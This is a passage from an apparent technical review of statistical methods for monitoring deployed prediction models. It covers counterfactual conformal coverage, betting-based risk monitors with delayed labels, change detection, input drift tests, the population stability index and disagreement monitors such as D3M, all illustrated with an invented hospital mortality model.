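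### Outcomes that the prediction changes

So far, the running case has assumed that flags don't affect who dies. Suppose instead that each day the senior doctor's reviews save three of the seven flagged patients who would otherwise die. The hospital then records eight survivors instead of five among its 12 flagged patients, and the model's apparent error rate rises from 8% to 11%. If the hospital responds by raising the threshold to reduce false positives, some patients will no longer get the reviews that would have saved them.

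Every label has arrived, but each describes only what happened under the care the patient received. To judge the model's forecast, the hospital needs to know what would have happened without a review. Statisticians call a patient's outcomes with and without the review "potential outcomes", and nobody can observe both.

*Counterfactual Online Conformal Prediction Under Adaptive Logging* (Qiao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly ordinary online methods can fail when some labels never arrive. For each possible action, the paper measures how often the prediction sets would have contained the outcome if that action had been taken in every case. In one simulation with a 90% coverage target, adaptive conformal inference covered only about 42% of the outcomes for a rarely chosen action. Coverage of the observed outcomes can still stay on target, because the rare action contributes so few of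 them.

The correction divides each observed error by the probability of the action taken. It assumes that, among cases with the same recorded information, the choice of action is unrelated to the potential outcomes, and that every action has at least some minimum probability π > 0 in every case. The coverage error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√(Tπ). If the hospital left 1% of patients unreviewed at random, a year's 36,500 admissions would provide about as much information on unreviewed outcomes as 365 patients.

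In a simulation with two actions, the weights reduced the worst gap between actual and target coverage from 25 points to 1.7. When the researchers supplied badly wrong probabilities, the weighted method did no better than the unweighted one. A version that also used a model of the errors kept the gap to 3 points, because its bias depends on the product of the mistakes in the two models. On data from a fashion retailer and the stock market, the unweighted method was already within about 2.5 points of the target, and weighting made little difference. These results assume that each outcome arrives before the next case. Qiao and colleagues list adapting step sizes to delay as an open problem.

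In medicine, the assumption about recorded information is often doubtful. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies patients after cardiac arrest, where treatment decisions determine whose recovery doctors can observe. Those decisions may depend on things staff notice at the bedside but never record. At the invented hospital, the minimum probability requirement also fails, because every flagged patient gets a review. If the senior doctor is sometimes away for reasons unrelated to the patients, and nothing else about the care differs on those days, the hospital could compare them with other days.

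Otherwise, the hospital would need to withhold review from a random group of flagged patients. Withholding it from 10% would give 36 such patients in 30 days, of whom about 21 would die. The hospital could then estimate that 42% of its flags are false positives, with a standard error of about 8 points. But if reviews save three in every 12 flagged patients, nine of those 36 would die for lack of a review, or about 110 patients over a year.

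A hospital that already knows its reviews save lives can hardly justify randomly withholding them from some flagged patients. Doing so is easier to justify if doctors are unsure whether reviews help, or if there are too few reviews for all the flagged patients and a lottery is a fair way to allocate them. The hospital could also withhold reviews only from patients just above the threshold, who are the least likely of those flagged to die. That would put fewer lives at risk, but the results would apply only to patients with similar scores.

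## How can late labels bound a monitor's false alarms?

The hospital also needs its labels to check whether the model's risk is still within tolerance. If it tests the model every morning with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm within 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%, even if the model never gets worse.

Podkopaev and Ramdas designed a test that the hospital can check as often as it likes. The chance that the test ever raises a false alarm is at most a chosen δ.

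### Two bounds and a tolerance

The null hypothesis, which the test assumes until the evidence against it is strong enough, is

current risk ≤ launch risk + tolerance.

For the hospital the tolerance is 5 percentage points, so the hypothesis is false exactly when a shift is harmful. The hospital doesn't know either risk exactly, so it replaces each with a bound:

1. From the 1,000 labelled patients at launch, it computes an upper bound on the launch risk, once. The chance that this bound is too low is at most δ/2.
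2. As new labels arrive, it keeps updating a lower bound on the current risk. These lower bounds form a confidence sequence, which means that the chance that any of them is ever too high is at most δ/2.

The monitor raises an alarm when the lower bound on the current risk exceeds the upper bound on the launch risk plus the tolerance.

Suppose the null hypothesis is true and both bounds are correct. Then the lower bound is at most the current risk, which is at most the launch risk plus the tolerance, which is at most the upper bound plus the tolerance. The monitor therefore raises no alarm. A false alarm can happen only if at least one of the bounds is wrong, and the chance of that is at most δ/2 + δ/2 = δ.

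The loss must have an upper limit, and the cases must be independent. The argument does not restrict how the inputs or outcomes may shift.

### Testing by betting

Podkopaev and Ramdas get their tightest bounds from an imaginary gambler. The gambler starts with one unit of money and bets that the model's error rate is above some value m, say 13%. After each label, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by

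1 + λ × (loss − m),

where λ is the stake. The gambler must choose the stake before seeing the label, and it must lie between 0 and 1/m so that the wealth can't become negative.

With a stake of 2, each error multiplies the wealth by 1 + 2 × 0.87 = 2.74, and each correct prediction multiplies it by 1 − 2 × 0.13 = 0.74. If the first six predictions are wrong, right, right, wrong, wrong and wrong, the wealth starts at 1 and becomes 2.74, 2.03, 1.50, 4.11, 11.3 and then 30.9.

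If the error rate is exactly 13%, the average multiplier is 0.13 × 2.74 + 0.87 × 0.74 = 1, so the game is fair. If the error rate is lower, the gambler loses on average. In both cases, a gambler who plans to stop on reaching 20 has an expected wealth of at most 1, so the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. More generally, when the null hypothesis is true, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ, which is Ville's inequality. The gambler has passed 20, so the hospital can reject an error rate of 13% or less at the 5% level, even though it checked the wealth after every patient.

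To get a lower bound, the hospital runs one gambler against every possible error rate m. The bound is the smallest m whose gambler has not yet reached a wealth of 1/δ. It is too high only if the gambler betting against the true rate has reached that wealth, which happens with probability at most δ. The stakes affect how fast the bound rises but not whether it is valid.

### An ordinary bound under repeated looks

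To show why an ordinary confidence bound is inadequate, Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated flips of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. They computed two lower bounds on that probability, each with δ = 0.1: the textbook bound, which is the average minus a multiple of its standard error, and the betting bound.

When they checked the bounds once, at a sample size fixed in advance, both had error rates of about 10% or less. They then generated 1,000 sequences of 1,000 flips, recomputed the bounds as the flips came in, and tracked the share of sequences in which each bound had been too high at any point so far. This share quickly passed 10% for the textbook bound but stayed below 10% for the betting bound.

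One can repair the textbook bound by dividing δ among the looks, for example by giving the i-th look 6δ/(π²i²). With δ = 5%, the thirtieth look gets about 0.003%. Podkopaev and Ramdas found that this gives much lower bounds than betting does, so alarms come later. The correction does not account for the overlap between looks, each of which reuses almost all the data from the one before.

They also tested the full procedure on simulated label shifts, with up to 2,000 new cases. The monitor raised alarms more often, and after fewer cases, when a shift increased the error rate more. It detected more of the harmful shifts with bounds that adapt to the variance of the losses, such as the betting bound, than with Hoeffding's bound.

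In an experiment on handwritten digits, a network trained on clean images received distorted ones, with a tolerance of 10 points. Only shifting the digits was consistently harmful, although to a person it looks like the mildest of the distortions tested. Another experiment monitored prediction sets with a coverage target of 90% on photographs with three levels of fog. Only the thickest fog consistently reduced coverage by more than the tolerance of 5 points. A hospital could use the same test to check whether a conformal guarantee still holds.

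### From 8% to 20%

Suppose the hospital chooses δ = 5% and splits it equally between the two bounds, giving each 2.5%. With 80 errors among 1,000 launch patients, the exact binomial upper bound on the launch risk is 9.9%. Adding the tolerance of 5 percentage points gives 14.9%, so the monitor raises an alarm when a gambler betting that the risk exceeds 14.9% reaches a wealth of 1/0.025 = 40.

Suppose the error rate rises from 8% to 20% on 1 June, and monitoring starts with that day's patients. The best stake against an error rate of 14.9% when the true rate is 20% is about 0.40. Each error then multiplies the wealth by 1.34, and each correct prediction multiplies it by 0.94. A day with 20 errors and 80 correct predictions multiplies the wealth by 2.57, so after four such days it is about 43.

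The labels for patients from 1 June are complete on 15 June, and those for patients from 4 June are complete on 18 June. The alarm therefore comes on 18 June, after 14 days of waiting for labels and four days of gathering evidence. By then the hospital has admitted about 1,700 patients, and the model has made about 200 more errors than it would have at the old rate.

Dubey and Huo (2026), in *Certified Adaptive Refresh*, give the general formula. If the true error rate is p and the gambler bets against b, the number of cases needed is roughly

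ln(1/δ) / [p ln(p/b) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − b))].

Here δ is 2.5%, the share for the lower bound, and the formula gives 391 patients. At this scale, the hospital might need only two days of labels or more than eight, depending on chance.

Four days is also optimistic because the best stake depends on the new error rate, which the hospital doesn't know. In one of Dubey and Huo's simulations, the error rate was 4 points above the limit from case 2,000 onward. A gambler who learned the stake from past outcomes had a median delay of 3,047 cases, which would be a month of admissions at the hospital.

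Uncertainty about the launch risk also makes it harder to raise an alarm. If the hospital instead tests against a fixed limit of 13%, as Podkopaev and Ramdas allow, it needs no launch bound, so the gambler can use the whole 5% false-alarm allowance and has to reach only 20.

| Error rate after the change | Limit tested | Days of new labels | Total with the 14-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14.9% (launch risk estimated) | 4 | 18 |
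| 20% | 13% (fixed) | 2 | 16 |
| 14% | 14.9% (launch risk estimated) | No alarm expected | – |
| 14% | 13% (fixed) | About 70 | About 84 |

The bottom half of the table shows the effect of the new drug from the first section, which raises the error rate to 14%. That shift is harmful, but the first version of the test would probably never detect it, because 14% is below the line of 14.9%. The limit on false alarms does not limit missed changes like this one, and the hospital would need about 3,000 launch labels just to bring the line down to 14%.

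### Losses that arrive out of order

In the calculation above, every label took exactly 14 days. Delays often vary, and the monitor could then process each loss as it arrives. Dubey and Huo prove that this keeps the false alarm guarantee under four conditions:

- The model and its threshold stay fixed, and calibration data supply the limit on its error rate.
- Given the calibration data, the errors are independent of one another, and each has a probability no higher than the limit.
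- Given the calibration data, the whole schedule of delays is independent of the whole sequence of errors.
- The gambler fixes the stake before each batch of labels arrives and keeps it for the entire batch.

The chance of ever raising a false alarm is then at most the gambler's δ plus the chance that the calibrated limit was wrong. If lateness carries no information about errors, knowing which labels arrive today doesn't change the chance that each one reveals an error. Each label then multiplies the wealth by at most 1 on average, and so does the whole batch, because the errors are independent.

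Dubey and Huo simulated seven patterns of delay, including fixed delays of up to 100 cases and random ones. With a false-alarm budget of 5%, between 1.9% and 2.2% of the runs without a harmful change ended in an alarm. A fixed delay postponed each alarm by exactly the length of the delay.

The third condition fails when errors are reported before correct predictions. Suppose the hospital learns of every error the next day but confirms correct predictions only on day 14. The error rate is still 8%, and the gambler bets against 13% with a stake of 1, so each error multiplies the wealth by 1.87 and each correct prediction multiplies it by 0.87. On the second day, the hospital learns of about eight errors among the first 100 patients. The fifth error raises the wealth to 22.9, which triggers a false alarm. The other 92 or so predictions were correct and would have reduced the wealth to almost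 nothing, but their labels arrive almost two weeks too late. A false alarm is practically certain within a few days, although the guarantee was supposed to limit its probability to 5%.

The hospital's real labels cause a milder version of this problem, because deaths arrive before survivals and the model is wrong for 30% of the patients who die. With the same stake, the wealth would typically reach 20 after about 33 deaths. The hospital would have recorded that many by about day 11, before it could confirm any survivals.

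As with calibration, the hospital can fix this by holding every label back until day 14, so that all delays are equal and the losses arrive in order of admission. It can also relax the second condition, so that errors need not be independent as long as each patient's chance of an error, given the outcomes of earlier patients, stays within the limit.

If the hospital can't follow every patient, it can decide before each admission whether to follow that patient, and the gambler bets nothing on those it doesn't follow. Leaving out patients because their outcomes proved hard to find could bring the bias back.

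### A change after a good year

So far the error rate rose on the first day of monitoring. Suppose instead that it stays at 8% for a year and then jumps to 20%. When risk may drift, the confidence sequence that Podkopaev and Ramdas use bounds the running risk, which is the average risk of all cases since monitoring began. After n bad days, that average is

(365 × 8% + n × 20%) / (365 + n),

which takes 494 days to reach 14.9%. By the test's own null hypothesis the monitor isn't late, because the average since launch really is within the limit. But the hospital wants to know about the patients it is treating now.

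*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) replaces the average with a stricter null hypothesis, that at every step the expected loss given everything that came before is at most ε. The monitor tracks the wealth of a single gambler who bets against this hypothesis, and it raises an alarm when that wealth reaches 1/δ. Ville's inequality again limits the chance of a false alarm to δ. The loss must lie between 0 and 1, but the cases needn't be independent and the data may shift in any way. The method assumes each label arrives before the next case, but if the delay is fixed, the hospital can run it 14 days behind.

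This null hypothesis becomes false as soon as the risk exceeds ε at any step. If the model's risk exceeds ε on one day in March, an alarm in September doesn't count as false, even if the hospital had fixed the problem by April.

Their experiments used ε = δ = 0.1 and 50 repetitions. In one, a monitor tracked how well a classifier separated familiar images from outliers as the share of outliers rose by 5 percentage points every 200 steps. Others used satellite images from several years and sensor data from a ship's turbine as its compressor wore out. Comparing the plain running average of the losses with ε led to false alarms. The betting monitors avoided these but took longer to raise an alarm, and the main version was the fastest of them. Unlike the test of Podkopaev and Ramdas, the plain average has no margin for chance, so its false alarms don't count against that test.

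Timans and colleagues also find that the delay can grow with the time before the change, because the gambler loses money while the model is doing well. With the stake of 0.40 from the running case, one normal day at 8% multiplies the wealth by 0.036, and recovering that loss takes three and a half days at 20%. A gambler who adapts the stake will bet almost nothing during the good year, which preserves the wealth, but may then be slow to raise the stake again. Using only recent cases makes the monitor react faster, but Timans and colleagues warn that it also raises the chance of a false alarm.

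The hospital could instead start a new test every day, each with a new gambler, and raise an alarm when any gambler's wealth reaches 1/δ. Podkopaev and Ramdas cite a 1971 result by Lorden that the average time to a false alarm is then at least 1/δ. With δ = 0.001, that is at least 1,000 days. If the hospital started a new test with every patient, the same δ would guarantee an average of only 1,000 patients, or ten days.

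The guarantee is weaker than before, since a monitor that runs long enough may be certain to raise a false alarm. In return, the monitor detects late changes much faster. A gambler who starts on the day of the change multiplies their wealth by 2.57 a day and reaches 1,000 after eight days of labels.

Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences*, get a similar result by combining two kinds of confidence sequence. The ordinary kind starts at launch and moves forward. Each day, the monitor also builds one that starts with the newest case and works back, so it bounds the risk over the last day, the last two days and so on, all simultaneously. To detect harmful shifts, the monitor raises an alarm when a backward lower bound exceeds a forward upper bound.

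If each confidence sequence fails with probability at most α, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/(2α) − 3/2. With α = 0.001 and one check a day, the average is at least 498 days. The bound is finite because the monitor builds a new backward sequence every day, and each adds a chance of failure.

Shekhar and Ramdas prove that the backward method's expected delay stays below a fixed limit however late the change comes, provided the forward sequence was correct until then and there were enough earlier cases to estimate the old risk. With a forward sequence alone, the delay in detecting any change at all grows roughly with the square root of the time before the change. The delay of the hospital's running average grows faster still, in direct proportion to the length of the good period, because the average must also rise past the tolerance. In an example with a change at step 800,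 the backward method raised its alarm at step 1,264.

Dubey and Huo show how to detect late changes while still bounding the probability of ever raising a false alarm. They start new gamblers at regular intervals, give the one in position m a share 1/(m(m + 1)) of the initial unit, and add up their wealth. The shares sum to 1, so Ville's inequality applies to the total. At the hospital, a gambler who starts on day 366 gets a share of about 1/134,000, so its wealth must grow by a factor about 134,000 times larger than if it had started with the whole unit. Because wealth grows exponentially, this takes only about 13 extra days.

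| Monitor, with a change after one year | Limit on false alarms | Days of new labels |
|---|---|---|
| Average risk since launch | 5% chance of ever having one | More than 494 |
| New test every day, alarm at 1,000 | At least 1,000 days on average | 8 |
| Weighted sum of daily gamblers | 5% chance of ever having one | 17 |

The last two rows assume the best stake, and the second row also assumes that the launch bound is correct. In all three rows, the labels take another 14 days to arrive.

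### When the hospital replaces the model

Over a year, the hospital may well retrain its model. Each new model needs its own limit on the error rate, and the chance that at least one limit is wrong grows with the number of models, as it does with repeated recalibration. Dubey and Huo therefore divide a single error budget among all the models, including any that the operator calibrates and then discards.

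The operator must choose the new model before collecting fresh cases to calibrate it. The hospital could run the new model silently alongside the old one on its next 1,000 patients, which would take ten days plus the 14-day wait. This assumes the mix of patients stays the same throughout. Reusing the old model's calibration scores is risky. When Dubey and Huo replaced a language model with a smaller one, answer sets calibrated on fresh data missed the right answer 9.9% of the time on average, against a target of 10%. Sets calibrated on the old model's scores missed it 16.4% of the time.

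The gambler, however, should keep its wealth when the model changes. Restarting with each new model is valid if the operator divides δ among the restarts, but it discards the evidence gathered under earlier models. In a simulation with a new model every 100 cases and an error rate 4 percentage points above the limit, monitors that restarted detected the problem in at most 4.5% of runs, compared with 99.9% for the monitor that never restarted.

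Dubey and Huo also replayed a language model's answers to exam questions, switching to a single subject after 500 questions. The monitor raised an alarm in all 210 runs with a harmful switch and in none of the 222 runs with a benign switch or no switch. Many of these runs shared the same questions and calibration data, so they are not 432 independent tests. The clean separation is also partly due to the choice of cases, since no switch put the error rate between 0.6 and 2.2 points above the limit, where detection is hardest.

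## What is a false alarm for a detector that only compares inputs?

A drift detector compares new inputs with old ones, so the hospital can run it on the day of admission. The hospital can limit its false alarms as strictly as those of a monitor that uses outcomes, but for this detector a false alarm is an alert when the inputs haven't changed, whether or not the model's errors have.

### Comparing two groups of patients

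The null hypothesis of a two-sample test is that two groups of cases come from the same distribution. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) write it without outcomes, as p(x) = q(x), where p is the distribution of the old inputs and q is that of the new ones.

The permutation test is the easiest version to follow. Suppose four old patients are aged 45, 52, 58 and 61, and four new ones are 66, 71, 79 and 84.

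1. Choose a measure of difference, here the gap between the mean ages: 75 − 54 = 21 years.
2. Pool the eight ages and split them into two groups of four in every possible way. There are 70 ways.
3. Count the splits with a gap of at least 21 years. There are two, the actual split and its mirror image.
4. Divide to get the p-value: 2/70, or 2.9%.

If the null hypothesis is true, all 70 splits are equally likely, so a p-value of 5% or less occurs at most 5% of the time. Here the hospital would reject the null hypothesis.

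In the nursing home example, the hospital compares 1,000 earlier patients, 400 of them older, with the first day's 100 admissions, 70 of them older. It can't list every possible split, so it shuffles the 1,100 patients at random 9,999 times. The smaller group usually gets between 33 and 52 older patients and practically never as many as 70, so the p-value is 1/10,000, with the actual split counted as one of the 10,000.

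The detector therefore raises an alarm on the first day. It correctly rejects its null hypothesis, but the alarm is a nuisance for the staff because the error rate of 11% is still within tolerance. The detector would almost certainly also raise an alarm if the older share fell to 20%, even though that would improve the error rate to 6%. The new drug is harmful but leaves the inputs unchanged, so the test still rejects only 5% of the time.

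More data can make false alarms more common, because smaller changes in the inputs become statistically significant. If the share of older patients rises from 40% one year to 41% the next, with 36,500 patients each year, the p-value is about 0.6%, although the error rate has risen by only 0.1 percentage points. Nguyen and colleagues criticise shift detectors for being this sensitive to harmless changes.

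Real patients have many inputs besides age. Rabanser and colleagues compared two ways to handle them. One tests each input separately and divides the 5% among the tests. The other computes a single measure across all inputs, the maximum mean discrepancy, which is large when cases resemble their own group more than the other group. Its p-value comes from shuffling cases between the groups. On image data, the best results came from running the images through a trained classifier and comparing its outputs, though this can miss a shift that leaves those outputs unchanged.

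Rabanser and colleagues suggest a way to judge whether a shift is harmful. The operator trains a second classifier to tell old cases from new ones, obtains true labels for the cases it scores as most likely to be new, and checks the original model on those. The hospital would again have to wait 14 days for the labels.

### Testing one patient at a time

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, test single cases. An inlier is a case from the same distribution as a reference sample, and an outlier is any other case. An algorithm trained on separate reference data gives odd-looking cases low scores, and the p-value for a new case is

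p = (1 + number of reference cases with the same score or lower) / (n + 1),

where n is the size of the reference sample. If 19 of 1,000 earlier patients score as low as a new patient or lower, the p-value is 20/1,001, or 2.0%.

The ranking argument behind conformal prediction also applies to this test. An inlier has at most a 5% chance of a p-value of 5% or less, so a hospital using that cut-off would wrongly mark about five in every 100 unchanged patients as outliers. The reference sample must contain only inliers, but the hospital doesn't need to know which of those patients died.

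This 5% doesn't limit the model's errors. The five survivors the model wrongly flags each day may all look ordinary, and the model may be right about a patient who looks odd.

The same formula can limit the model's false positives if the hospital uses only survivors as the reference sample. Suppose it ranks each new patient's model score against the scores of the 900 calibration patients who survived, treats high scores as unusual, and flags patients with a p-value of at most 20%. This gives exactly the same threshold that conformal risk control gave earlier for limiting false positives to 20% of survivors. But the hospital needs outcome labels to know which calibration patients survived.

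Combining many p-values can cause too many false alarms, because they all depend on the same reference sample. If that sample happens to contain few odd-looking patients, new patients seem odder than they should. Bates and colleagues studied this effect on Fisher's test, a standard way to combine p-values to test whether a batch contains any outliers. Suppose the hospital checks a month's 3,000 admissions against 1,000 earlier patients. With that ratio and large samples, a test designed for a 5% false alarm rate has an actual rate of 20.5%. For the unluckiest tenth of reference samples, the rate is above 70%. Bates and colleagues derive a correction for Fisher's test. They also prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of inliers among the cases marked as outliers, works without a correction.

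### Betting against an unchanging world

Running these tests every day would inflate the false alarm rate, as it does for tests of labelled errors. Conformal test martingales avoid this by using another imaginary gambler. *Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) describes a version in which each new case gets a score, and its rank among all the scores so far gives a p-value, with ties broken at random. If the cases are exchangeable, these p-values are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the gambler bets against that.

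One possible bet multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.5 − p, which averages 1 if the cases are exchangeable. A p-value of 0.1 multiplies the wealth by 1.4, and one of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. Fourteen p-values of 0.1 in a row would turn 1 into about 111. By Ville's inequality, a gambler who starts with 1 has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100 while the cases remain exchangeable.

That limit holds for any score, but the score determines which changes the gambler can profit from. Vovk and colleagues trained models to predict the quality of white wines, ran the martingale on 1,000 more white wines, and then switched to red. The table shows the median number of red wines before the wealth reached 100.

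| Score | Needs labels? | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest training case | No | 29 |
| Signed error of a neural network | Yes | 55 |
| Absolute error of a neural network | Yes | 88 |
| Absolute error of a support vector model | Yes | 720 |

The score that doesn't use labels reacted fastest, even before counting any label delay, but it would also react to harmless changes in the inputs. Vovk and colleagues note that the label-based scores don't react if the model predicts well on the new inputs, which is sensible because the model then doesn't need retraining.

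But a label-based score doesn't reliably separate harmful shifts from benign ones. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated slow drifts using a score that falls when the model does badly. The martingales behaved similarly whether the drift was benign or harmful, because they compare new data with earlier data, not with a tolerated error rate. When a harmful shift was present from the first case, there was no earlier period to compare it with, so the martingales' wealth didn't grow.

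As with labelled errors, a gambler who loses money during a quiet period is slow to detect a late change. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, show that the delay can then grow in proportion to the time before the change. Their solution resembles the weighted gamblers of the previous section and likewise limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. If the change comes after T cases, the main term in the delay is

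ln(T) / D,

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new distribution is from the old. Their method learns its score from the data, and a poor score lowers D and so lengthens the delay.

If the hospital records only whether patients are older or younger, D for the nursing home is 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.4) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.6) = 0.184. After a quiet year of 36,500 patients, the main term is 57 patients, less than a day's admissions. For the new drug, D is zero for every score that uses only inputs, so waiting longer does not help detect the change.

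### Making allowance for some shifts

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a system designed to ignore changes like the one in the nursing home example and still detect changes like the one in the drug example. It runs two martingales, the first of which uses only inputs. When the first martingale's wealth passes a set level, the system starts to estimate weights from the inputs, as in weighted conformal prediction. The second, main martingale applies these weights to the old cases when it ranks a new one.

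With the correct weights, the nursing home's p-values are uniformly distributed again, so the gambler can't expect to profit. The main martingale uses scores that depend on outcomes, so at the hospital it would run 14 days late.

Its null hypothesis is that patients with the same inputs have the same chance of each outcome as before, and that the estimated weights are correct. Prinster and colleagues use the two martingales together to suggest a cause:

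| Inputs-only martingale | Main martingale | Suggested cause |
|---|---|---|
| High | No alarm | A covariate shift that the weights can handle |
| High | Alarm | A covariate shift too extreme for the weights |
| Low | Alarm | Concept shift |

The null hypothesis doesn't involve the model's error rate. If every new patient were older, its error rate would be 14%, above the hospital's limit. An alarm from the main martingale would still count as false, because weights of 2.5 for older patients and 0 for younger ones would account for the change exactly. The weighted prediction sets would keep their coverage, but the model's flags would be wrong too often. Conversely, a concept shift that makes outcomes easier to predict can trigger an alarm.

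The false alarm guarantee also needs two technical assumptions. The first, bag sufficiency, is that a new case may depend on which cases came before but not on their order. Independent cases always satisfy this. Without bag sufficiency, a gambler can make money on average even when the weights are exactly right. Early versions of the paper omitted this assumption.

The second assumption is needed because the practical version ranks every new case against the same old ones, which creates the kind of dependence that spoiled Fisher's test. To restore the guarantee, Prinster and colleagues assume that the calibration scores match their true distribution exactly. That can't be strictly true with only 1,000 patients, so the hospital should treat the false alarm limit as approximate.

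In experiments, the weights reduced needless alarms. One test used a survey of medical spending, with a benign shift after the 500th of 3,000 cases. Coverage stayed at or above its 90% target, but on average over 200 runs, the ordinary martingale still crossed its alarm threshold, while the weighted one didn't. In a test on photographs, the ordinary martingale reacted to a very mild change in brightness, and the weighted one raised an alarm only at the most severe level tested.

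Prinster and colleagues measured how quickly the system detected concept shifts in three datasets. When the probability of ever raising a false alarm was limited to 1%, the weighted martingale took 116 to 190 cases on average, compared with 537 to 803 for the test by Podkopaev and Ramdas. The ordinary martingale was about as fast as the weighted one. These shifts came after a period of normal data, which suits martingales, and only an alarm from the test by Podkopaev and Ramdas provides evidence that the risk itself has risen. When the researchers instead controlled the average time to a false alarm, the weighted martingale was much faster on only one of the three datasets.

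### Cut-offs without an error rate

Banks often use a simpler rule, the population stability index (PSI). It divides an input into groups and adds up

PSI = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) × ln(pᵢ/qᵢ),

where qᵢ is the old share of cases in group i and pᵢ is the new share. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data quality measures for medical AI, gives the rule of thumb that a value above 0.2 is a significant change. For the two age groups, the nursing home gives 0.3 × ln(1.75) − 0.3 × ln(0.5) = 0.38, well above the cut-off. The new drug gives zero, apart from chance variation.

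The 0.2 isn't a probability. Yurdakul and Naranjo, in *Statistical properties of the population stability index*, make the same criticism of the cut-offs 0.10 and 0.25, which banks use without regard to how often they cause false alarms or miss changes.

*Ensure A/B Test Quality at Scale with Automated Randomization Validation* (2022) treats the PSI as a statistical test, which lets us calculate the false alarm rate that a cut-off implies. If nothing has changed, the PSI divided by (1/n + 1/m) approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with B − 1 degrees of freedom, where n and m are the two sample sizes and B is the number of groups. The table applies this to ten groups and 1,000 earlier patients.

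| New patients | Approximate chance of a PSI above 0.2 with no change |
|---|---|
| 50 | 39% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | Practically zero |

The same cut-off is therefore far too sensitive for a small ward, but in a large hospital it does not flag small changes that a statistical test would detect. With 1,000 new patients, a test with a 5% false alarm rate would reject at a PSI of only 0.034. The operator may want to ignore such small changes. In *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) find rules of thumb hard to justify statistically, but also doubt that p-values are useful for the large samples that banks often have.

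Banks use these measures because they may have to wait 12 months to learn who has defaulted. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a new lender that checks everyone's credit record for marketing. Each customer then has one more enquiry on file, so a model that counts enquiries rates them as riskier, although their true risk hasn't changed. The index can't distinguish this from an influx of customers who really are riskier. It can also stay low while inflation or higher interest rates make the same customers less able to repay.

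## What do label-free deterioration monitors guarantee?

Drift detectors and the population stability index react to any change in the inputs, harmful or not. A deterioration monitor should raise an alarm only when the model has got worse, and it has to do so without labels from the new period. It can't detect the effect of changes like the new drug, which leave the inputs as they were. Its limit on false alarms therefore depends on assumptions about how outcomes relate to inputs.

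### Alarms from disagreement

Two models can be equally accurate on old patients and still make different predictions for new ones. If one predicts that a new patient will die and the other predicts that the same patient will survive, one of them must be wrong, and the old data may not show which.

Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, built a monitor called Detectron on this idea. For each batch of new cases, it takes four steps:

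1. Train an alternative model of the same type as the deployed one to predict the old labelled cases correctly and to disagree with the deployed model on the new batch. Disagreement gets so little weight that one more correct old case counts for more than disagreement on the whole batch.
2. Train up to four more alternatives, each on the new cases that no earlier one has disagreed about.
3. Record the share of the batch on which at least one alternative disagrees with the deployed model.
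4. Compare this share with the results for 100 batches of old cases that the model didn't train on, and raise an alarm if it is above their 95% quantile.

The 5% limit on false alarms applies when the new inputs have the same distribution as the old ones. Detectron therefore has the same kind of guarantee as a drift detector, although it tests for changes that affect the model.

Detectron needs the training data at hand and has to train new models for every batch. Nguyen and colleagues designed D3M, short for Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring, to avoid both. It works in three stages:

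1. **Train.** The deployed model is a neural network whose last layer produces a range of plausible scores for each case instead of a single set. The model predicts the class with the highest average probability.
2. **Calibrate.** D3M draws a batch of held-out old cases and generates 5,000 alternative sets of predictions for it. It records the largest share of the batch on which any set differs from the model's own predictions, and repeats this for 1,000 batches.
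3. **Deploy.** D3M does the same for a batch of new cases and raises an alarm if the maximum disagreement reaches the (1 − α) quantile of the 1,000 recorded values.

Suppose the hospital uses batches of 100 patients with α = 5%, and the 95% quantile is 20 patients. The hospital then raises an alarm if any of the 5,000 sets differs from the model on at least 20 of today's patients.

D3M builds these sets by drawing each patient's alternative prediction from the model's own probabilities. A temperature setting controls how random the draws are. At a temperature of 1, the chance that a draw differs from the model's prediction is one minus the model's confidence. If the model predicts survival with 70% confidence, 30% of the draws predict death. Average disagreement across a batch is then one minus average confidence, so D3M largely tests whether the model has become less confident. Nguyen and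 colleagues used a temperature of 1 in three of their four experiments.

### The false alarm bound

The theory covers an idealised D3M, which searches every model in a chosen class that is accurate enough on the old labelled data and finds the one that disagrees most with the deployed model. Nguyen and colleagues state that its false alarm rate is at most

α + (1 − α) × O(exp(−nε₀² + d)).

Here n is the number of labelled training cases, and d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the class of models is. For a linear classifier, d is the number of inputs plus one. The safety margin ε₀ is how far an alternative's measured error must be below the deployed model's true error rate. The extra term allows for alternatives that look accurate on the training data but aren't. The O means that this term may be larger by some constant factor.

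The extra term can be large. With 20 inputs and a margin of 2 percentage points, the exponent becomes negative only when n exceeds 21/0.02² = 52,500, which is almost a year and a half of admissions at the invented hospital. The real hospital data in the same paper had 900 features and about 72,000 training patients, so even a linear classifier would need a margin of more than 11 points for the exponent to be negative. About 4% of those patients died, so predicting survival for everyone would be wrong about 4% of the time. The margin can't exceed the model's error rate, so for a model that accurate the formula sets no useful limit on false alarms.

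The theory also makes several assumptions:

- There are only two classes.
- A fixed rule determines the outcome from the inputs, and the same rule applies before and after deployment. This excludes concept shift. It also excludes two patients with identical records of whom one dies and the other survives.
- The bound applies to a single batch, not to repeated tests.
- No sufficiently accurate alternative disagrees with the deployed model more often on new cases than on old ones.

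The last condition matters most because it excludes every benign shift that increases disagreement, and those are the cases where the hospital would want protection from false alarms.

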